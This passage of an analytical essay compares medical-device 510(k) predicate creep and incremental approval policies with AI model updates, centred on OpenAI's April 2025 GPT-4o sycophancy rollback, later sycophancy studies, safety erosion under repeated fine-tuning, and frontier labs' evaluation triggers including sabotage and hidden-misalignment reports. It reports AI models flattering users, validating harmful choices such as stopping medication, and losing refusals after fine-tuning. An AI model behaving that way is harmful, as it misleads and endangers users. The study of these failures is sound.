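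Lefkovich and Rothenberg used product codes, the three-letter labels that the FDA gives to groups of devices with the same use and similar technology. Comparing 50 designs in detail would take a long time, and the public records often lack the necessary information. A new code suggests that a different kind of device has entered the chain, and they found 15 codes in total. The table shows a few of the ancestors, which are not consecutive in the chain.

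| FDA clearance | Device | Type, according to its product code |
|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | CCS100 | Cryosurgical unit, which destroys tissue by freezing it |
| November 1993 | AESOP, which positions an endoscope automatically | General laparoscope |
| July 1997 | Monarch laparoscopic manipulator | General laparoscope |
| July 2000 | Control system for endoscopic instruments | Computer-controlled surgical system |
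| February 2009 | da Vinci Si | Computer-controlled surgical system |

Five branches of older tools lead to a central group made up almost entirely of computer-controlled systems. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, could obtain clearance for a new type of machine by combining features of several familiar instruments.

Product codes are a rough measure of change. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA had applied them inconsistently. Some of the 15 codes also cover forceps, shears and similar tools, so they partly reflect the variety of instruments the robot can hold. The evidence behind these clearances was often limited. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an earlier study of the ancestry of surgical robots, in which only 19 clearances (7.3%) came with clinical data and 73 (27.9%) came with no supporting data.

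Seven devices on the list of ancestors, all made by Intuitive Surgical, had 98 recalls between them, including 24 of the da Vinci Si itself. All 98 recalls were in the middle of the FDA's three grades of severity. The study does not show that predicate creep caused the faults, and it has no comparison group of robots approved in another way.

### A recalled hip implant

Harm to patients is much better documented for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) found 95 different devices in its ancestry. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg's summary of the study, the ASR XL combined three design characteristics that its manufacturer, DePuy, had matched to different predicates. Each had its own record of safe use, so the implant went on sale without a clinical trial,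 and no one had tested how the three would interact in a patient.

About 93,000 people worldwide received an ASR implant between July 2003 and August 2010, when DePuy recalled it, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. The figure includes a second version, which resurfaces the hip joint instead of replacing all of it. Some implants came loose or dislocated, and some patients had fractures. Others had a harmful reaction in the surrounding tissue or raised levels of cobalt and chromium. The problem showed up after a few years in national registries, which record how often patients need another operation.

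The 510(k) route cannot account for all of this harm, because the implant was sold in Europe, under different rules, before it reached the United States. Premarket approval, the stricter US process, might not have prevented the harm either. Redberg told UCSF (2013), her university, that premarket approval does not always include randomised trials, and she called for both the stricter process and such trials. A short trial could still have missed faults that took years to appear.

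### The Institute of Medicine's criticism and Shapiro's defence

The Institute of Medicine objected that a clearance does not establish that a device is safe. The FDA decides only whether the device is equivalent to an earlier one, which may never have been assessed for safety. The institute also found that the FDA's data systems were too poor to trace a current device back to its origins.

Robles (2021) later had the same difficulty tracing these chains in *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, which began with 532 orthopaedic devices that the FDA had cleared in 2020. He could identify the immediate predicates of about 99% of them, but he could fully trace 79% through two links, 34% through three and only 9% through four. Public records for devices cleared before 1996 rarely name a predicate.

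The institute wanted the FDA to replace the 510(k) route. Shapiro, a lawyer in private practice, replied that the alternative, Congress's original plan, had already failed. Under that plan, equivalence was to play a minor, temporary part, but the FDA took 14 years just to classify existing device types and issued few of the performance standards that were supposed to control class II devices. Premarket approval takes far more work, and he considered it impractical for thousands of moderate-risk devices a year. He also regarded the equivalence test as a real safeguard, since the predicate must be relevant and the FDA can demand clinical data.

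Shapiro even welcomed the loss of a fixed baseline. Until 1990, a manufacturer had to compare its device, directly or through a chain of earlier devices, with one sold before the 1976 law. Congress then allowed comparison with any legally marketed device, so reviewers were no longer tied to 1976 technology and the standard could rise as devices improved. But the standard rises only if manufacturers choose good predicates. In its 2023 draft, the FDA recommended avoiding predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. It had earlier considered publicising clearances that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but dropped the idea partly because an old implant may have a long safety record, while newer software may be more secure.

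The hip implant is weaker evidence against the 510(k) route than it first appears, because metal-on-metal hips were class III devices that the FDA had not yet moved to premarket approval. Shapiro called such cases a transitional problem. But RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as saying that Congress ordered a schedule for the transition in 1990 and that the FDA had still not finished it in December 2012.

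Shapiro makes a strong case against requiring premarket approval for every device. The FDA could instead keep the comparisons and fully assess some of the most heavily used predicates. In Robles's data, the predicates three links back appeared more than 17,000 times but included only about 3,400 different devices, so one assessment could provide evidence about many later products.

### Changes to a manufacturer's own device

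A manufacturer that changes a device it already sells needs a new clearance if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in intended use. The manufacturer itself decides whether a change meets these criteria. In 1997 the FDA issued advice on how to decide, and it first tried to replace that advice with a draft in 2011. Manufacturers complained that the draft would greatly increase the number of submissions, and Congress withdrew it the next year, according to the law firm Sidley (2017).

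The FDA's final guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version in their most recent clearance, not the version they last sold. They should submit the device again when several changes together reach the threshold for a new submission. McCarty's *Small Changes; FDA and the 510(k)* (2017), published in the trade publication BioWorld, said that a new device had to be compared only with its "immediate antecedent", which a manufacturer could easily take to mean the version last sold.

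The two readings can lead to different results. Suppose the FDA clears an infusion pump that delivers a drug to within 2% of the set dose, and a further 2 percentage points of possible error would count as a significant change. The manufacturer then switches to cheaper parts in five steps, each of which adds half a point. If each step is compared with the version last sold, none is significant, and the pump ends up with a possible error of 4.5% without a new clearance. If each step is compared with the version last cleared, the fourth brings the added error to 2 points, and the manufacturer has to seek a new clearance.

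The baseline therefore stays fixed between clearances. But if the FDA clears the pump with the 4% error, that version becomes the new baseline, and later changes are measured from there. For the new clearance, the FDA compares the pump with a predicate rather than assessing it in full, and the predicate could be a competitor's pump that also has a 4% error. The system can thus catch cumulative drift within one product but still allow it along the chain of predicates.

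In nonbinding guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together. A new submission should describe earlier changes that did not need clearance if they concern details covered in the first submission. An altered warning label should be included, but a new resistor on a circuit board usually does not need to be. This gives reviewers some of the information about total change that the NRC decided in 1999 not to require from nuclear operators. Until a change requires a new submission, the manufacturer keeps the record of changes and must show it to an FDA investigator on request.

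The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies the same rules to software. An update usually needs no clearance if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the cleared specification. It usually needs clearance if it could significantly affect how the device performs its clinical task. The FDA warns that even routine code maintenance can have unexpected effects, especially in programs without clear boundaries between modules.

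### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

Under these rules, a program that learns from new patients might need a new submission for every worthwhile update. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting a manufacturer describe its planned changes, and the procedure for checking them, in its first application. If the FDA approved both, the manufacturer could later make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 as the "predetermined change control plan", in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

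The FDA completed its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a plan, the manufacturer lists the specific modifications it intends to make, sets out the data, tests and pass marks it will use for each one, and weighs the benefits and risks in an impact assessment. The FDA recommends that the assessment compare each modified version with the unmodified device, explain how one modification affects another, and cover the combined effect of all of them. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan.

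Section 515C also limits predicate creep. When other manufacturers use the device as a predicate, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA reviewed, not a version updated under the plan.

Feng and colleagues give the example of ContaCT, a program that alerts a specialist when a brain scan suggests a blocked large vessel. In the manufacturer's evaluation, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. A plan for such a program might allow retraining on more scans as long as neither figure falls by more than 2 percentage points. The plan would also have to specify which earlier version the drop is measured from, and how sure the manufacturer must be that the drop is within the limit. The 2019 proposal did not specify these details, and Feng and colleagues set out to supply them.

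### How a non-inferiority test works

Their policies use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether an update could plausibly be worse than an older version by more than the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, and the manufacturer runs both versions on new scans from 600 patients with a blocked vessel. The update misses 19 blockages that the old version found and finds 17 that the old version missed, so its sensitivity is a third of a percentage point lower.

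Another 600 patients would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of the number of disagreements divided by the number of patients, or √36 / 600, which is 1 percentage point. For a test at the 5% level, the manufacturer subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed difference:

$$-0.33 - 1.645 \approx -1.98$$

The update narrowly passes, because the lower limit is within 2 points of the old version. If the update had missed 20 blockages and found 16, the limit would have been −2.31 and the update would have failed. An update that is truly 2 points worse has about a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries ten such updates, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

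### Five updates with a 2-point margin

Bio-creep can occur even if every measurement is exact. In the next example, a program starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and its manufacturer proposes five updates. Specificity rises slightly each time, so every update meets the condition of improving at least one measure. The columns show what happens if the manufacturer compares each update with the current version, the first version or every version approved so far.

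| Update | Sensitivity | Current version | First version | Every approved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | 91% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | 89.5% | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| 4 | 88.5% | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| 5 | 87% | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| **Sensitivity at the end** | | **87%** | **88.5%** | **91%** |

If each update is compared only with the current version, the program falls 5 points from its best result. If each update is compared with the first version, the program can't fall below 88%, but it still loses the improvement from the first update and ends 1.5 points below where it started. Comparing each update with every approved version raises the minimum to 90% as soon as the program reaches 92%. Feng and colleagues use this strictest comparison in both of their recommended policies, and call an approval bad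 if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one.

### Limiting errors over the whole sequence

They then limit the expected number of bad approvals over a set period, or window. If the limit is 0.2 and the manufacturer proposes ten updates in that window, it could test each at the 2% level:

$$10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$$

Even if all ten updates were unacceptable, the manufacturer would expect to approve at most 0.2 of them by mistake, compared with up to 0.5 if it tested each one at the usual 5% significance level. This allowance resembles a change budget, but it limits the expected number of wrong approvals rather than the amount of accuracy lost.

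Each update must pass a comparison with the oldest approved version, then with the next oldest, and so on. Testing stops at the first failure. Because an update has to pass every comparison, the manufacturer can run each one at the 2% level without using more of its allowance.

The stricter level makes good updates harder to approve. In the example with 600 patients, the test at the 2% level would subtract about 2.05 points from the observed difference, so an update that performed exactly as well as the old version would narrowly fail. With 900 patients and the same rate of disagreement, it would subtract about 1.7 points, and the update would pass.

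The manufacturer regains its allowance as old tests drop out of the window. Otherwise the allowance would eventually run out, and the manufacturer could approve no more updates. A second policy also returns some of the allowance whenever an update proves better than the last benchmark, which had itself beaten the one before it. A manufacturer cannot earn this reward by alternating between two equally good versions.

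### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues tested six policies in simulations, with 50 runs of each. The margin was 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between worsening and improving every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end.

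| Policy | Steady deterioration | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit bad approvals, with rewards for improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When proposals steadily deteriorated, the simple baseline that compared them only with the current version lost about 7 points, and specificity fell by a similar amount. Comparing them only with the first version prevented most of that loss, but it allowed earlier gains to be lost in the second simulation. The two policies that limited bad approvals did well in both simulations.

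A third simulation shows how testing can delay improvements. The manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patients, so its proposals were generally better than the last. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity above 95%. Averaged over the whole run, however, sensitivity was 92.2% with no testing, 84.0% with comparison to the current version and 82.5% with either limit on bad approvals. Most of the delay therefore came from requiring any test, and limiting errors over the whole sequence lowered the average by only another 1.5 points. That further loss was somewhat larger when each proposal brought a large improvement of 4 points.

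### What the method requires

The method depends on new test data that represent the patients who now use the device. The manufacturer has to collect these data after it has finalized the update, because repeatedly adjusting a program to the same test cases can raise its score without making it better for new patients. If rural hospitals adopt the program but the test scans all come from cities, even a very large sample can give the wrong answer.

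The manufacturer also has to find out whether the program was right. For brain scans, specialists can examine the images and agree on an answer. Checking is harder for a blood test that predicts cancer, such as one the company GRAIL was developing when Feng and colleagues wrote. Its evaluation relied on doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months, and a positive result could affect what patients and doctors did. Many uses of a general AI model have no single correct answer.

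How the versions perform relative to one another must also stay fairly stable. In the last simulation, proposed updates were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The policy that limited bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version it would have kept if it had approved no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* confirms that the original guarantee holds only if successive patients come from an unchanging population.

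Even in a stable population, the policies cannot limit errors indefinitely without holding back many useful updates. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with updates approved automatically in between. If that analysis covered the whole device and set the next baseline, it would resemble a nuclear plant's ten-yearly review, but happen far more often.

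## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

Many questions that people ask a general chatbot have no single correct answer, so an update can change how it treats people without lowering any test score. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website, repeats a CNN report that ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you" to a user who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening.

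### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and gave a single cause, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account of 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes several causes and explains how the update got through testing.

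### What OpenAI combined and tested

In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For such an update, staff often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model. The changes combined in the April update included ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data.

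OpenAI therefore tested the changes together. The model generally did well on fixed question sets in subjects such as maths and coding, and on tests of its behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked it, so testing the whole system did not help. The pharmacy's safety test failed for a similar reason, because it had no question about a father and a daughter.

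Experienced staff also talk to each new model before its release. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

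The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because OpenAI judges such tests partly by how often users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it had just used the same kind of clicks to train the model. If that training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery would also have improved its test results.

### How a new reward signal can weaken an old one

In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Its explanation focuses on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which OpenAI scores the model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal.

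The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6. Two teams each propose adding a signal that reflects what users like. Both signals give the candid reply 5 points and the flattering one 9, and each would make up 20% of the total score.

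| Signals in use | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Primary signal (80%) and one new signal (20%) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Primary signal (60%) and both new signals (40%) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Each new signal cuts the candid reply's lead by 1.2 points. Each team tests its own signal and finds that the candid reply still scores higher. With both signals, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes flattery more likely. The primary signal still scores the candid reply higher by as much as before, but it now has less weight.

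OpenAI could check its explanation by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but neither account reports such an experiment. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Research on other models suggests that sycophancy has sources other than user feedback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of publicly available models, saved at different stages of training. Every model deferred to claims in a user's question before any training as an assistant. The habit of abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every version with later training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces most of the increase in three families of models to supervised fine-tuning,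 in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than to later training on preferences. If GPT-4o developed similarly, the thumbs-up signal probably strengthened an existing tendency, which would fit OpenAI's remark that another signal had been holding it in check.

### One bad release or a slow build-up

The episode is strong evidence that changes can interact within a single release, even though OpenAI's explanation of the mechanism is provisional. It is weaker evidence of slow drift over many releases, because users noticed the change within days and OpenAI responded by restoring the previous version. If the sycophancy had built up evenly over five updates, undoing the last one would have removed only about a fifth of it.

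The restored version also showed some sycophancy. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, later tested GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, in conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. When tested in ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour, which included sycophancy, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Some of that sycophancy may have accumulated over earlier updates, or GPT-4o may have had it from the start. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same sycophancy test on every version since May 2024.

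### Behaviour from one version to the next

Developers release updates far more often than new models. The OECD article reports an analysis of 143 changelogs (published lists of changes) from five companies between October 2023 and January 2025. The analysis classed 61.1% of the updates as potentially increasing systemic risk, for example by adding features, and only 4.8% as concentrating on safety. But changelogs describe intended changes, so finding side effects such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which nobody at OpenAI intended, requires testing the versions themselves.

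In a well-known early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured changes in behaviour, not a loss of ability. One test asked whether numbers were prime, and all of them were, so a model that switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no would seem to have lost a skill it may never have had. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also put the same questions to the same version twice and found that its answers disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, so a difference of that size between two versions could be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this check the closest published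 counterpart to its own test for random variation.

Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change in 2025. They compared their October results for GPT-5 with an August benchmark that used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name in OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting professional help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, so a difference in the test procedure is less likely to explain the change.

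OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The timing is consistent with this update causing the reversal, but Kirgis and colleagues did not show that it did. If it did, the change was a large improvement, but anyone relying on the August results would still have misjudged the model.

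Specifying an exact version does not fully solve the problem, because a provider can also alter the software that runs the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers from the same model version in June and August. One component of the model's bias had halved and another had stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

Whether a new version looks better or worse depends on which earlier version it is compared with. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models with 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy and rated the answers from 1 (none) to 5. The smaller "Flash" models averaged 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.71 in 2.5 and 1.53 in 3.0. The 3.0 Flash model was therefore better than the 2.5 model but slightly worse than the 2.0 model. The best model of generation 3.0 scored 1.42, about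 the same as 2.0 Flash.

These figures should be read with caution because Keough worked alone and his main judge was a Gemini model, the same model that scored 1.42. A judge from another company gave lower scores on average. The five people who checked a sample of the ratings were Keough, three family members and one other person. However, the rise in generation 2.5 appeared in all three rounds of judging.

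Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found little drift across the industry. They sent 54 models from eight companies 60 standard opening messages, each from a user leaning towards one of two choices, and counted the arguments for and against that choice in the reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's preferred choice than against it. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.136). The result covers only first replies, and a flat average across companies can hide a model that becomes more sycophantic and then improves, as Gemini did.

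### Repeated fine-tuning

Researchers can study cumulative drift more directly by training one model several times in a row. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. After each round, they scored the model's safety out of 100, based on its refusals of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its lack of bias. They then repeated the series with their own method for preserving safety.

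| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Coding | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

None of the five subjects was meant to make the model less safe. Over the first three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, its average score on medical, legal and coding tasks rose from 38.2 to 62.7, and its general knowledge barely changed. A developer who looked only at those results would have approved the model. But the first round lowered its safety score by 13 points, so even a simple safety test would have detected the problem. The ordinary series shows that safety losses accumulate, but these losses were too large for a reviewer to mistake for minor ones.

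The series with SafeAnchor looks more like approved drift. It lost about 2 points per round, which a reviewer might well accept, and almost 10 in total. The method mainly steers training away from the directions in the model's parameters that matter most for safety. After each round, it also compares the model's refusal rate with a fixed baseline, the original model's rate, and retrains the model on safety examples if the rate has dropped by more than 5%. Adding this check raised the score after three rounds by only 1.5 points, from 83.7 to 85.2. The check covers only refusals, so it can miss a loss of truthfulness or an increase in bias.

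Safety sometimes declines less steadily. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a harmful dataset raised the success rate of attacks from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through the data. Training on maths and code caused a similar but milder decline. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which models stayed stable for several training steps and then failed rapidly. A developer with a change budget could therefore use little of it in nine updates and far exceed it in the tenth.

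Kaplan's experiments show how a test can miss drift. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model behaved the same whether none or three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and a clear change appeared only at 90%. The same trained models became steadily worse as the share rose when reasoning was switched off. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore expose users to drift that its tests missed. Kaplan deliberately induced the drift in small models, so his results do not show how often this happens in commercial ones.

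### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to the impressions of expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", so it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

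OpenAI seems to have kept at least part of the last promise with its October 2025 update. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the new default model with the version of 15 August, although it came out 24 days after the update.

OpenAI also measured less sycophancy in gpt-5-main, which the *GPT-5 System Card* names as the successor to GPT-4o. In a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI reports that its sycophancy score, on which lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early tests with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the reduction but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

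Independent tests by Kirgis and colleagues support the claim of improvement, though they covered only 14 conversations per model in each interface. In these tests, GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply in ChatGPT. Neither set of results can show how much the new release process contributed, because GPT-5 was a new model and OpenAI had also changed its training methods.

Sycophancy remained common in 2026. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reports failure rates from 26.2% to 64.4%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the test is different. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but made all eight more likely to fail in conversations that called for empathy. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in those conversations rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A developer that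 tested only for sycophancy would have counted the instruction as an improvement.

OpenAI did not promise to compare new versions with a fixed earlier one. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking, the previous model of its kind, as the main one "to baseline against". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports that GPT-5.5 is on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking in tests for disallowed content, and that the declines in most categories are not statistically significant. With a moving baseline, declines too small to detect in any one comparison could add up over several releases.

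## How AI developers and laws decide when a changed model needs full assessment

A developer that compares each model with the one before it still has to decide when to assess the latest model in full. AI developers set their own rules for this, mostly in voluntary policies on catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that sabotage their developers' work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them had rules on when or how often to evaluate a model. Laws in the European Union and California add duties to these voluntary rules.

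Suppose a developer releases ten updates to a model over a year, each making it slightly more capable or slightly less safe. A rule accounts for their combined effect if it requires the developer, at some point, to compare the current version with the last one it fully assessed, or to assess the current version from scratch.

### Triggers based on computing power

The first policies relied on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

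| Developer | Early trigger for new evaluations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | Effective compute more than doubles |
| Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (2023) | Effective compute rises fourfold, or three months pass |
| Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models (2024) | Effective compute rises sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress accumulate |

If each of the ten updates raises effective compute by 20%, then after *n* updates it is $1.2^n$ times that of the last assessed model. The fourth update would cross OpenAI's threshold (2.07 times), the eighth Anthropic's (4.30) and the tenth Google DeepMind's (6.19). These triggers therefore catch the cumulative increase, as long as the developer keeps measuring from the same model.

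In October 2024 Anthropic changed its trigger for a comprehensive assessment to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, since the last model it had assessed this way. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The earlier policy also called for tests to leave a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, but Anthropic could not predict capabilities confidently enough with its methods to establish one.

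All three companies have since replaced these multiples with judgements about whether a model has changed enough to need full assessment. Anthropic also uses a fixed schedule. Outsiders can check a multiple more easily than a judgement if they know how much computing power the developer used. But computing power is a poor guide to some kinds of change. For example, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 probably came nowhere near doubling the model's effective compute.

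### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available Claude model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic describes the threats it considered, the evidence about each model, the protections in place and the absolute risk that remains, and must explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

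Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report or a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

The baseline for this off-cycle rule moves each time Anthropic covers a new model. Anthropic does not define "significantly" with a number, but suppose it meant 20% higher on some index of capability. Ten updates of 5% each would raise the index by 63%. But if a system card analysed the risks of each update, every new model would be only 5% more capable than one Anthropic had already covered, so no update would meet the condition.

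Scheduled Risk Reports can catch the cumulative change that the off-cycle rule misses. At least two are due each year, so only about five of the ten updates can accumulate between them. Each report considers absolute risk, so its conclusion need not depend on how small each update was. Of the three companies' policies, this is the closest to a nuclear plant's periodic review, but it covers only catastrophic risks and would not necessarily detect a gradual rise in flattery.

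The reports also let Anthropic correct its earlier assessments. The August report disclosed that filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A test of the latest Claude model would not have revealed the lapse, because it was in how Anthropic applied a protection and not in the model.

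Anthropic's policy also includes some fixed baselines. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests imagining that team with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Ten small increases in helpfulness would therefore all count toward the threshold, however much the previous Claude model already helped. But a fixed baseline is less useful if the threshold changes, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for both these weapons and the automation of AI research.

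Before introducing the current system, Anthropic used a fixed baseline for sabotage risk, comparing later models with a named model rather than with whichever was released most recently. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. An earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) set conditions under which its analysis would also cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

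Some of the evidence in the new reports comes from earlier models. One of the August report's four arguments against severe hidden misalignment is that Anthropic's experience with its previous models makes it unlikely. The same report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Like the running hours of an old machine, experience with earlier models becomes weaker evidence about a new version as the differences between them accumulate.

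Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports. The policy requires outside review only if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, requests it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check of whether it followed the procedure, but this doesn't assess whether its conclusions were right.

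### Google DeepMind's last assessed version

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. The assessment examines how close a model is to defined danger levels in areas such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A later version needs another assessment only if it meets two conditions:

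- It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google DeepMind believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

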